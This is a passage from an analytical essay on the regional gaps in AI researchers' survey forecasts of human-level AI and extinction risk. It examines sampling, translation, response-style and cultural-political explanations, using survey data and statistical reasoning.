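Sceptics who refuse to take the survey barely change the regional gap if they are equally common everywhere. Their refusals could have created the gap only if they were concentrated among people educated in Asia, and the little evidence available suggests the opposite. The critics quoted by Scientific American work in the United States and the Netherlands. AI Impacts presumes that people who studied in the United States are more likely to recognise the survey's organisers than people who studied in Europe or Asia. If recognising the organisers deters sceptical Americans or attracts worried ones, the survey overstates concern in the North American group, and the true gap is larger than the recorded one.

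The public data might allow a better test, which is to check whether the regional gap also appears among respondents who have thought little about the subject. If it does, enthusiasm or hostility towards the survey is unlikely to be the cause. There are only about 620 such respondents, so the margin of error on the gap would be about eight points, and the test could confirm only a fairly large difference.

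A new survey could better test whether selective response explains the regional gap by following AI Impacts' suggestion to pay some people much more than $50 and measure how their answers differ. If it did this separately for researchers educated in each region, and the gap stayed the same as response rates rose, selective response would be a much less plausible explanation.

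## Language, translation and habits of answering

Even if every invited researcher had answered, a regional gap could appear because people from different regions understand the questions differently or have different habits when giving percentages. Translation is an obvious possible cause, but only in translated surveys.

### Which survey was in which language

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is entirely in English, with no option to change the language. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the 2023 questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the other AI Impacts surveys were almost certainly in English too.

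| Survey | Language | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | English | the questionnaire itself |
| AI Impacts, 2016, 2023 and 2024 | almost certainly English | nearly the same questions as in 2022 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | English | their own account |
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | almost certainly Chinese | they recruited Chinese participants, partly through WeChat |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | Chinese | their own account |

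Because the AI Impacts surveys were in English, a bad translation can't explain why Asian-educated respondents gave higher extinction estimates or earlier HLMI forecasts than others. Some respondents may have used translation software, but nobody recorded this. Translation is a problem only in comparisons between Chinese-language and English-language surveys. Within the AI Impacts surveys, the possible problem is that many people answered difficult questions in a second language.

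### Reading difficult English

The general extinction question is a single 22-word sentence, and the loss-of-control version has 27 words. Both contain "disempowerment", a word seldom used in machine learning papers. Respondents who skip it will answer about extinction alone and should give a lower probability. The probability should be higher if they understand the word but overlook "permanent and severe", because they are then answering a much broader question.

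Respondents could also misread the loss-of-control version. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and a 50% chance of extinction if they do, should answer 10% (0.2 × 0.5). But a hurried reader might take the loss of control as given and answer 50%. If this mistake were more common among Asian-educated respondents, it would raise their estimates on that version more than on the other two. The public data may be detailed enough to check for this pattern.

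Misreading is a less plausible explanation for Asian-educated respondents' early HLMI forecasts. The HLMI question includes several instructions, such as to consider feasibility and not adoption, and respondents who miss one have an extra reason to give a later date. Poor comprehension of the instructions would therefore make Asian-educated respondents' forecasts later, but their forecasts are earlier than everyone else's. Respondents could still give too early a date if they relied on the label "high-level machine intelligence", which sounds less demanding than its definition.

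Some respondents certainly misunderstood the questions about dates. Grace and colleagues found that 196 people, or 7% of the 2023 respondents, gave probabilities that fell over time, as if HLMI were less likely to arrive within 20 years than within 10. They removed these answers. One likely cause is that people gave the chance of HLMI arriving during each separate period. Someone who expects a 10% chance in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 40% in the following twenty should enter 10, 40 and 80. If she enters 10, 30 and 40 instead, her answers never fall, so they stay in the data, and her forecast looks much later than it is. If Asian-educated respondents made this mistake more often, it too would have narrowed the observed gap.

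The European answers are evidence, though only moderate, that reading in a second language is not the main cause of the regional differences. Most Europeans, like the Asian respondents, read the questions in a second language, but their median for extinction was 5%, the same as the North American one. The evidence is only moderate because equal medians can hide a difference of several points. Another comparison is possible with India, where universities mostly teach technical subjects in English. In 2016, the Asian-educated respondents who had not studied in China, most of whom had studied in India, gave HLMI forecasts almost as early as those of the Chinese-educated group.

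Text that respondents read earlier in the questionnaire could also affect their estimates. In the 2022 form, the extinction questions follow two blocks on AI safety. One reproduces the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine may pursue a badly chosen goal too literally, with allusions to King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. If the argument persuades people, it may persuade fluent readers more, which would raise estimates outside Asia and narrow the gap. In 2023, 1,322 people answered a question about Russell's argument and 1,329 answered one about the priority of safety research. Comparing the two groups' extinction estimates within each region would show whether the argument had any effect.

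Even the question about region is open to interpretation. The options in 2022 were Asia, North America, South America, Africa, Oceania, Europe, "Other" and "Don't want to say". The form did not list the Middle East, so a graduate of a university in Tel Aviv or Tehran had to choose between "Asia" and "Other".

AI Impacts tested its questions by having people explain what they thought each one meant as they answered. This is a good way to find confusing wording, but only for the kinds of people who take part, and AI Impacts does not report how many of its testers were native English speakers. Respondents could also comment on how they had interpreted the questions. Sorting those comments by region would be an easy way to check whether interpretations differed, although few people may have written any.

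### Wording effects as a yardstick

The surveys' experiments with wording show how much a change in reading can alter an answer. In 2023, the HLMI forecast was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years, a ratio of 2. Full automation of labour was forecast to be 93 years away, compared with 24 for HLMI, a ratio of almost 4. The ratio between everyone else and the Asian-educated group was only about 1.6. A difference in reading could easily be large enough to produce the regional gap in timelines, provided it affected one region much more than the other.

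Suppose, for example, that the choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities made no difference to Asian-educated respondents, who would forecast HLMI in 17 years either way. Everyone else also says 17 years with fixed probabilities, but a later date, x, with fixed years. Since 39% of respondents had studied in Asia, the recorded figure of 34 years for fixed years requires roughly

0.39 × 17 + 0.61 × x = 34

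so x is about 45 years. Combining 17 and 45 gives everyone else a forecast of around 30 years, 13 more than the Asian-educated group. The gap in the 2023 survey was 11 years. In other words, nearly the entire regional gap could come from one of the two wordings, with no gap at all in the other.

There is no direct evidence that this happened, but comparing the regional forecasts for each wording would settle it. If the gap between regions is about the same size with both wordings, this explanation is wrong. The 2016 regression doesn't settle it, because it included region and wording as separate predictors and did not test whether the effect of wording varied by region.

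Confusing HLMI with full automation of labour would have to be surprisingly common to have the same effect. Suppose that people who read the HLMI question correctly give it a 60% chance within 28 years on average, while those who answer as if it were about full automation of labour give 20%. If m is the share of people outside the Asian-educated group who confuse the two, and their group's average at 28 years is 50%, then

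60 × (1 − m) + 20 × m = 50

so m is 25%. A quarter of everyone else would have to misread the question, and none of the Asian-educated group. The 60% and 20% are rough guesses based on the published forecasts.

Wording has a smaller effect on catastrophe estimates. The share of respondents giving at least 10% varied by only ten points across the three versions of the question. Even if every Asian-educated respondent had read all three as the loss-of-control version, the share of that group giving at least 10% would have risen only from 46.5% to about 51%. That increase is slightly less than the smallest regional gap consistent with the published medians, if those medians combine all three versions. Confusing the versions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but assuming that a loss of control will happen could change answers much more.

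### What happens to the key terms in Chinese

Another problem in comparing the Chinese surveys with the AI Impacts surveys is that some key terms have no exact Chinese equivalent. Corvino and Li give 强人工智能 as the Chinese for "strong AI". The next two rows of the table list common translations, and the last row lists phrases a translator might choose, since "disempowerment" has no settled equivalent.

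| English | Chinese | Literal meaning | What a reader might take it to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong AI | 强人工智能 | strong artificial intelligence | human-level AI, or a machine with a mind of its own |
| general AI | 通用人工智能 | general-purpose artificial intelligence | human-level AI, or a versatile chatbot |
| existential risk | 生存风险 or 存在风险 | risk to survival, or risk to existence | extinction, or a serious threat to people's way of life |
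| permanent and severe disempowerment | 永久且严重地丧失权力 or 丧失能力 | permanent and severe loss of authority, or loss of ability | machines ruling people, or people becoming incapable |

"Strong AI" is ambiguous in English too. The philosopher John Searle used it in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Zeng and Sun define it by ability, without mentioning consciousness, but some of their participants argued that strong AI was impossible because machines cannot have consciousness or emotions. They were apparently thinking of something closer to Searle's idea. Someone who believes that machines will never be conscious could answer that strong AI is impossible and still expect HLMI within 20 years.

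The definitions also set different standards. HLMI has to outperform human workers, while strong AI only has to match people but must be autonomous and able to adapt to challenges in its environment. Forecasts of the two would not be comparable even with perfect translation.

Their participants also understood "existential risk" fairly broadly. Those with academic honours gave reasons that included competition for resources and AI attacking people who do not share its ideology. In Zeng and Sun's summary, they thought strong AI may "challenge or even destroy humanity". Challenging humanity is much less severe than causing its extinction, so it is easier to answer yes. The 68% who saw an existential risk may therefore include some people who would give extinction a very low probability.

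"Disempowerment" would be the hardest word to translate in a Chinese version of the AI Impacts question. A translation based on 权力, meaning power or authority, suggests that people lose political control. One based on 能力, meaning ability, suggests that people can no longer do things for themselves, which some readers might think is already happening as people come to rely on software. Respondents would probably give higher estimates for the second version.

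Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used 前沿人工智能, "frontier AI". Frontier AI means the most advanced systems at any given time, even if they change society very little, whereas transformative AI must change it profoundly. The substitution probably did not affect their findings on catastrophe, because none of their nine questions, as printed in English, contains the term "transformative AI".

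A larger problem with one of those findings is that the question doesn't match the answers. In English, the question is how worried students are that AI could threaten the human race, but Corvino and Li report the share who "agreed". They then compare that share, 17%, with an American poll in which 44% called extinction caused by AI very likely (17%) or somewhat likely (27%). Worry, agreement and likelihood are different things, so the gap between 17% and 44% would be hard to interpret even if both surveys had been in English.

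Translation can also distort later reports of a survey's results. Corvino and Li misread the dates in Zeng and Sun's survey, probably because of an unclear sentence in the English version of the key findings, which says that around 90% of participants believe that "after 2120" would be "even more promising" for strong AI.

### Back-translation and measurement equivalence

The usual check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation. One person translates the English into Chinese, another who has not seen the original translates it back, and the researchers compare the two English versions. If "permanent and severe disempowerment" comes back as "serious and lasting loss of ability", the Chinese needs revising. Neither Corvino and Li nor Zeng and Sun reports using this method. Corvino and Li write that they framed their questions so that people would probably answer the same way in either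 language, but they present no test of this.

Back-translation is better at finding translation errors than at finding differences in what readers associate with a term. A translator would correctly turn 通用人工智能 back into "artificial general intelligence" even if most Chinese readers pictured a chatbot when they saw it.

What researchers ultimately need is measurement equivalence, which means that people with the same opinion give the same answers whatever group they belong to. If b is a person's actual belief and g is their group, then for every possible answer y

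P(y | b, g) = P(y | b)

A question is equivalent for two groups if, among people with the same belief, the answer does not depend on the group. If Chinese respondents who think extinction has a 5% chance typically write 10%, and American respondents with the same belief write 5%, the question is not equivalent.

Nobody can observe beliefs directly, so testing whether a question works the same way for different groups requires at least two questions about the same thing. Nearly all respondents to the 2023 survey estimated both the chance of extinction and the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. An analyst could take everyone who gave the bad outcome, say, a 5% chance, and compare the extinction estimates of respondents educated in Asia with those of the rest. If the Asian-educated respondents consistently gave higher extinction estimates, the extinction question probably works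 differently for them. If the groups' estimates matched, a real difference in opinion would be more plausible. The test is imperfect because people can have good reasons to answer the two questions differently, but it requires no new survey.

### Judging risks in a foreign language

In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), the psychologists Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An tested whether people make different decisions in a foreign language. In one experiment, 121 Americans who had learned Japanese chose between two medicines for a deadly disease. One would certainly save a third of the patients, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In English, nearly 80% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 47% when they were described as lives lost. In Japanese, around 40% chose it with either description.

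In another of their experiments, students at the University of Chicago who spoke Spanish as a second language could accept or refuse each of a series of favourable coin-toss bets for real money. They accepted 54% of the bets in English and 71% in Spanish. Keysar and colleagues suggest that a foreign language creates emotional distance, which makes a possible loss less frightening. A meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues (2021) also found that using a foreign language affects people's choices in moral dilemmas and their decisions about risk.

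These are choices rather than estimates of probability, so they are only indirect evidence about extinction. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Savadori (2015) provide more direct evidence in *The effect of foreign language in judgments of risk and benefit*. People judged hazards such as air travel, climate change and biotechnology to be less risky and more beneficial when they read about them in a foreign language. If AI researchers react the same way, answering in English lowers the catastrophe estimates of Asian-educated respondents and makes them more hopeful. This could help explain their optimism about HLMI, but it would make their higher extinction estimates more surprising, and the real gap would be larger than the recorded one.

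The medicine experiment also suggests that people may be less sensitive to wording in a foreign language. That would fit the scenario in which Asian-educated respondents forecast HLMI in 17 years under both wordings. But describing outcomes as lives saved or lost is quite different from fixing the years or probabilities in a question, and Europeans reading in English should show the same effect. None of these studies tested AI researchers, who work in English every day and may have little of the emotional distance that students have from a language they are still learning.

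### Midpoints, extremes and round numbers

In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) studied about 5,000 secondary school students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States. On seven-point scales, Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than North Americans did, and US students chose the ends more often than the other three groups did. The differences were small and did not change how the countries' average answers compared.

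On a percentage scale, a mild preference for the middle could have a surprisingly large effect on small probabilities. Suppose people shift their answer a fraction w of the way from their belief b towards 50%:

answer = (1 − w) × b + w × 50%

A respondent who believes the chance is 5% and moves a tenth of the way to the midpoint (w = 0.1) answers 9.5%. This habit almost reproduces the gap between the regional medians of 5% and 10%.

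The five-outcome question gives some reason to doubt this explanation. The equivalent of the midpoint there is an even split of 20% per outcome, so a preference for the middle should bring Asian-educated respondents' answers closer to 20%. But their medians were further from 20% than the North American medians for both "on balance good" (30% versus 25%) and "on balance bad" (10% versus 15%). Only their median for "extremely good" was closer.

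The timeline questions offer another test of whether a preference for the midpoint explains a regional gap. In the fixed-years wording, people fill in probabilities, so the preference can influence their answers. In the fixed-probabilities wording, they fill in numbers of years, which have no midpoint, so a gap that also appears there must have another cause.

Midpoint answers can't explain much of the difference between the two Chinese surveys either. In Corvino and Li's survey, 19% of students were neutral or uncertain about whether AI threatens the human race. Even if all of them had really agreed, the share agreeing would have been 36%, far below the other survey's 68%.

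In *Response Styles in Cross-National Survey Research* (2006), Anne-Wil Harzing compared students in 26 countries and found that language affects these habits. People chose more middle answers on English-language questionnaires and more extreme ones on questionnaires in their own language. The better their English, the more extreme their answers were. A tendency toward middle answers in English would raise low catastrophe estimates among people who read it as a second language, the opposite of the effect that Hadjichristidis and colleagues found. Harzing's participants were university students answering rating scales, so it is unclear how far her results apply to researchers who work with probabilities.

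Studies of probability judgement have found a different pattern again. In the 1980s and 1990s, the psychologist J. Frank Yates and colleagues gave people in several countries general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Participants chose one and stated how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. Someone who averages 80% confidence but gets 70% of the answers right is overconfident by ten percentage points. Chinese participants were typically more overconfident than Americans, while Japanese participants were not.

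Overconfident people give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. An overconfident researcher who considers extinction unlikely might write 1% instead of 5%. If Chinese-educated researchers shared this habit, most of their catastrophe estimates would be too low, and the few who think extinction likely would give estimates that were too high. Japanese researchers would not share it, which is another reason not to treat "Asian" answering habits as uniform. The participants were mostly students, and a habit that appears in quiz questions may not carry over to predictions about events decades away.

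The habit of choosing round numbers could matter more, because the medians depend heavily on whether people choose 5% or 10%. AI Impacts discusses the worry that respondents write a small number such as 5% when they mean a far smaller chance. The small number people choose may vary by region. Chinese and Japanese both have everyday words for a tenth as a unit (成 and 割), which may make 10% a more natural way to express "a small but real chance". This is a guess, and it would not apply to India, but the data could test it. If rounding explains the gap, the Asian-educated group should have fewer answers of exactly 5% and more of exactly 10% than everyone else, with about the same shares below 5% and above 10%.

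### An experiment with bilingual researchers

The best way to measure the effect of language would be to recruit Chinese researchers who read English well and randomly assign each one an English or a Chinese version of the same questionnaire. The two groups would then differ only by chance in seniority, subfield, place of work and opinion, so any difference in their answers too large to be due to chance would come from the language or the translation.

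Suppose 45% of one group and 55% of the other give extinction a probability of at least 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.10² ≈ 390

people, or 780 in total. Detecting a difference of six points would again take about 1,090 people per group.

Finding enough participants would be difficult but possible. AI Impacts reached 18,459 authors in 2023, about 46% of whom had probably studied in Asia. If half of that group had studied in China, as in the 2016 HLMI comparison, that would be around 4,200 people. At a 13% response rate, about 550 of them would take part, so the experiment would need more venues or a larger reward.

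If the Chinese version produced lower catastrophe estimates than the English one, answering in English could be raising the estimates of Chinese-educated respondents in the AI Impacts surveys. If it produced higher estimates, the real regional gap could be larger than those surveys found. If the two versions produced estimates within a few points of each other, language probably wouldn't explain a large gap, at least among Chinese researchers who read English well.

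A difference between the versions could still come from the translation rather than from reading in a foreign language. To check, the team could translate the Chinese version back into English and randomly give native English speakers either that version or the original. If their answers also differed, the translation had changed the meaning of the question.

The team should send the invitation in both languages and assign each participant a language only after they agree to take part. Otherwise, an English invitation might attract different people from a Chinese one. The team would also have to count how many people in each group quit on seeing the questionnaire, since researchers who dislike answering in English might leave before reaching the question about extinction.

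## Cultural and political explanations

If sampling and language do not fully explain the 2023 results, researchers educated in different regions may really think differently about AI. Culture and politics are the obvious possible reasons, but it is easy to invent an explanation that accounts for only one result.

### What an explanation has to predict

A good explanation has to fit three findings about Asian-educated researchers. They expected HLMI earlier than researchers educated elsewhere did, they were more hopeful about its overall outcome, and their extinction estimates were no lower. Their median extinction estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the others, but the underlying difference may be small.

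Early forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) appeared in three surveys, while the difference in hopefulness was small and the extinction result comes from 2023 alone. Failing to account for the forecasts therefore counts against an explanation more than failing to account for the difference in hopefulness.

The table shows what seven proposals predict for Asian-educated researchers, each in its simplest form.

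| Proposal | Earlier HLMI? | More hopeful? | Extinction estimate no lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater optimism about technology | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experience of rapid economic growth | Yes | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Different ideas of machines and control | No clear prediction | Yes | No |
| State plans and funding | Yes | Yes | No clear prediction |
| Limits on public speech | No clear prediction | Yes | No |
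| Rivalry between the USA and China | Yes | No | Yes |
| Less contact with AI safety groups | No | Yes | No |

None of these explanations predicts all three findings. Economic growth and state plans imply nothing definite about extinction, so they neither conflict with the findings nor explain the higher median.

Combining proposals can explain why people are both hopeful and afraid of the worst. Optimism about technology could cause the hope, and rivalry the fear. But with seven proposals, some combination would fit almost any result, so a combination is only convincing if it also predicts something nobody has checked yet.

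### Optimism about technology

Polls of the general public are the main evidence that people in parts of Asia are more enthusiastic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. More than 80% of people in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. China and Indonesia had the highest levels of excitement, and fewer than half of the people in either country were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. (Ipsos supplied the Chinese figures for 2025 directly to Stanford, and they may not appear in its own published reports.)

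Attitudes vary within Asia in these polls. In India, nervousness rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country, while excitement rose by only two. India's shift matters here because the country supplied the second-largest group of Asian-educated respondents in 2016.

*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 52 people from Germany with 60 from China. Each participant rated 15 scenarios about AI's future, drawn at random from 71, so each scenario received only about 11 German and 13 Chinese ratings. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about the benefits to society, and the Germans were more cautious. The participants were not AI researchers, and both groups were convenience samples, meaning people the team could easily reach.

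The study also measured how perceived benefits and risks contributed to a person's overall view of a scenario:

- China: overall value = 0.484 × benefit − 0.463 × risk
- Germany: overall value = 0.715 × benefit − 0.337 × risk

The Chinese participants were more optimistic but still gave risk almost as much weight as benefit, while the Germans gave it less than half as much. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Sindermann and others, in which a Chinese sample accepted AI more readily than a German one but was no less afraid of it. Asian-educated researchers showed a similar pattern, as they were more hopeful but did not give lower extinction estimates.

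This suggests that the optimism proposal should distinguish between believing AI will be powerful and believing it will be good. Someone who expects AI to be very powerful should expect HLMI early and give more probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The Asian-educated group fits this only partly, since its median probability was higher for "extremely good" but not for "extremely bad".

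The 2016 occupation forecasts are a problem for both versions because European-educated respondents, not Asian-educated ones, gave the earliest date for automating AI research. These groups were small, however.

### Why a public may not represent its researchers

American AI experts differ more from the American public in their views of AI than many countries differ from one another. According to Stanford HAI, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults. The gap was 48 points for the economy and 40 for medical care. In the Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans expected AI to improve their own jobs, only seven points below the worldwide average of 40%. The questions were different, but being an AI expert appears to matter much more for this opinion than being American.

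People who find AI useless or harmful are unlikely to spend years training to build it. If this is true in every country, researchers everywhere come from the more enthusiastic part of the public, and national differences may be much smaller among them than in the population as a whole. Education and age could also narrow these differences. A 20-country study by S. Wang (2025), cited by Brauner and colleagues, found that social characteristics explained most of the variation in attitudes to AI. Men, younger people and the more educated were more positive. AI researchers in China and the United States are alike in these respects and unlike many other adults in their countries.

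National polls could still be relevant if researchers absorb the attitudes of the society they grow up in. But these polls cannot show how much of a national difference remains among people who choose AI as a career. Neither can the survey of elite Chinese students, in which only 17% were worried about AI threatening humanity.

### Rapid growth and ideas about control

An economy that grows by 8% a year becomes ten times as large in 30 years, while one that grows by 2% does not double. Someone who grew up in the faster-growing economy may find it easier to imagine machines taking over every job within a few decades. If growth also made their family richer, they may expect the next transformation to go well too.

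An eight-country survey of more than 10,000 people by Kelley and others (2021), which Brauner and colleagues summarise, gives some support to an economic explanation. The main reaction to AI was excitement in India, Brazil and Nigeria, and worry in the United States, Canada and Australia. India shares little cultural tradition with Brazil or Nigeria, but all three are developing countries. However, Brazil's economy grew slowly in the 2010s, so income may matter more than growth.

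Comparing Japan with China could help separate the effects of growth and culture. Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s, so if growth explains the early forecasts, younger researchers educated in Japan should give later dates than those educated in China. If something common to East Asian cultures explains them, the two groups should give similar dates. No published results from the 2023 survey separate the two countries.

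Another proposed explanation is that Asian traditions make people less afraid of sharing control with machines. *Ethical Roots of Chinese AI*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, links Chinese thinking on AI to Confucianism, Legalism, Taoism and communism, and contrasts its focus on the group with a Western focus on individual rights. Someone who thinks a machine could become a trustworthy member of society may see its growing power as less of a disaster.

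Even if that is true of some people, it should lower extinction estimates, and it does not explain early forecasts. It also treats very different countries as sharing one tradition. India has no Confucian or Legalist heritage, yet the mostly Indian-educated part of the 2016 Asian group also gave early HLMI forecasts. The hope of merging with intelligent machines is not specifically Asian either, since the American inventor Ray Kurzweil has promoted it for decades.

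### Whom researchers trust

Political attitudes are easier to test because one survey asked researchers about them. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the part of the 2019 survey of conference authors on politics and ethics. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). The table gives average ratings by where respondents took their first degree. The Asian group includes the Chinese group, and the North American group includes the US group.

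| Organisation rated | Asia | Europe | North America | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Chinese government | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.14 |
| Government where they do research | 1.30 | 1.64 | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Military where they do research | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| United Nations | 1.58 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.85 | 1.73 |
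| European Union | 2.15 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 2.06 | 1.64 |
| Intergovernmental research body | 1.89 | 2.22 | 2.14 | 2.09 | 2.13 |

Each respondent rated only five organisations, so the regional averages come from 22 to 42 people and the national ones from 12 to 27. The Asian and European ratings of the United Nations, for example, differ by 0.23, with a margin of error of about 0.39.

Researchers from every region trusted international bodies more than national governments, and governments more than militaries. The only large political divide was over trust in the Chinese government, which Chinese-educated researchers rated at 1.30 and US-educated researchers at 0.14. Asian-educated researchers also trusted the European Union more than North American-educated researchers did, by 0.47 (± 0.38).

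Chinese-educated researchers also trusted technology companies more. Their average trust, estimated by regression, was about 1.56 for Western companies and 1.29 for Chinese ones, compared with 1.16 and 0.46 among US-educated researchers. People who expect the companies that build HLMI to behave responsibly have a reason to be hopeful about it.

But this trust seems to be specific to Chinese-educated researchers. Across all organisations, people educated outside China, Europe and the United States, a group that includes Indian graduates, gave ratings 0.40 points lower than Chinese-educated people, and US-educated people gave ratings 0.36 points lower. If trust explains the hopefulness in the 2023 survey, that hopefulness should appear mainly among Chinese-educated respondents and hardly at all among Indian-educated ones. Trust also does not explain an early HLMI forecast or a high extinction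 estimate.

### State plans, rivalry and safety groups

Researchers who have seen the Chinese government's support for AI might expect faster progress, but Chinese-educated respondents were already forecasting HLMI within 28 years in 2016. The government published its national AI plan, which it has backed with public money, in 2017. Earlier industrial strategies, such as Made in China 2025, covered much more than AI. The HLMI question also concerns what will be feasible anywhere in the world, so a researcher educated elsewhere who knows about Chinese funding has the same reason to forecast it sooner.

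Rivalry between the United States and China could also make HLMI arrive sooner, and make its arrival more dangerous if each side neglects safety to win. Such rivalry would explain both early forecasts and high extinction estimates, but it should make people less hopeful.

The 2019 survey is weak evidence against rivalry as a general explanation for the Asian-educated group. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage the risks of US–China competition over AI. The average was 1.84 among Asian-educated researchers and 1.86 among North American-educated ones. Chinese-educated researchers averaged 2.26, but there were only 17 of them, and the difference from the US-educated average of 1.90 was not statistically significant. Without them, the average for the rest of Asia was about 1.6, the same as for Europe.

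Rivalry could even lower extinction estimates if Chinese researchers come to see extinction as an American talking point. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that American talk of "existential risks" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies essential partners in controlling them. Because rivalry could explain either a high or a low estimate, this explanation needs more detail before the surveys can test it.

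Organised AI safety groups are concentrated in the United States and the United Kingdom, and might raise concern among researchers there. Respondents to the 2019 survey rated their familiarity with AI safety research from 0 to 4. The average was 2.48 among US-educated researchers and 1.98 among Chinese-educated ones, a difference slightly larger than the margin of error. The difference between North America (2.45) and Asia as a whole (2.16) was smaller and could be due to chance.

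Despite their lower familiarity, Asian-educated researchers rated the importance of making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values higher than North American-educated researchers did, with averages of 2.51 and 2.18 out of 3. They rated surveillance lower (2.39 versus 2.52), so they were not simply giving high ratings to everything. The alignment difference is just outside the margin of error, but the survey covered 13 issues, so it could still be a chance result. Researchers from different regions gave similar answers on whether safety research deserved more priority.

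In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about AI's effects gave higher extinction estimates. If safety groups had mainly influenced North Americans, the North American median should have been higher than the Asian one. Aggressive campaigning could have put some Americans off, but there is no regional evidence of such a reaction.

Observers also disagree about how far these groups' ideas have reached China. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a post on the forum LessWrong, claims that people in China were paying no attention to an official AI guideline that some Western readers saw as a sign of concern about AI risk. More recently, AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that the Chinese technology press has warmly received Western writing on AI risk. The day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published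 a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, an influential WeChat account posted an accurate and admiring summary.

People in both countries may mean different things by "AI safety". The Chinese term, 人工智能安全, can cover both safety and security. Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) argues that safety had risen on Beijing's agenda but remained tied to technological progress and competition with other countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against assuming that Chinese and Western views are converging, even though major Chinese companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024.

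### Private answers and public statements

Politics can change what researchers believe or what they are willing to say. State media that constantly praise AI might make researchers more hopeful, which would affect their answers to a private survey as much as their public statements. Fear of losing a job or a grant mainly affects what they say in public.

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, describes how to interpret public statements under Communist Party rule. Experts usually avoid contradicting official policy, and some repeat a message because officials have told them to. But experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a position, so the subjects they choose are some evidence of what they think. They may also want to be seen as members of a far-sighted international elite.

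A survey removes most, but perhaps not all, of these incentives. The people who ran the 2019 survey knew who the respondents were, because they looked up their backgrounds online. They later withheld individual answers because outsiders might be able to identify people in such a small field. A cautious researcher could reasonably worry about being identified when answering a question about the Chinese government, but an estimate of the probability of extinction seems less sensitive.

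Limits on speech would lower Chinese extinction estimates only if the authorities disapproved of high ones, and recent evidence suggests that they tolerate discussion of the subject. In interview excerpts that China Daily published in February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), Yi Zeng, co-author of the 2021 Chinese survey, told a People's Daily commentator that developers should slow down rather than risk an irreversible disaster. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American advocacy group. The official position was less developed in October 2023, but China's ambassador to the United Nations had already warned that summer that AI could become a "runaway wild horse".

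Researchers in other countries face pressure too. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* describes how critics in the press and the US government attacked the idea of cooperating with China on AI safety after two Chinese experts joined a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026.

A technique called randomised response could show whether people hide their views even in surveys. Each respondent privately tosses a coin. On heads she answers "yes" whatever she thinks, and on tails she answers truthfully whether she gives extinction a probability of at least 10%. Nobody can tell what an individual "yes" means, but if Y is the share of people who say yes, the true share is

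p = 2Y − 1

If 75% say yes, for example, the true share is 50%. If a direct question in the same country finds only 40%, people are probably concealing high estimates. Comparing this difference across countries would show whether concealment distorts the regional gap. The coin toss adds noise, so when the true share is near one half, the method needs about three times as many respondents as a direct question for the same precision.

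### Chinese scientists on the record

In the autumn of 2023, as governments prepared for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, several Chinese scientists signed a joint statement with Western colleagues. The statement came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists. The signatories warned of an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes two of the statement's demands: that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and that governments set limits beyond which a system must be shut down immediately.

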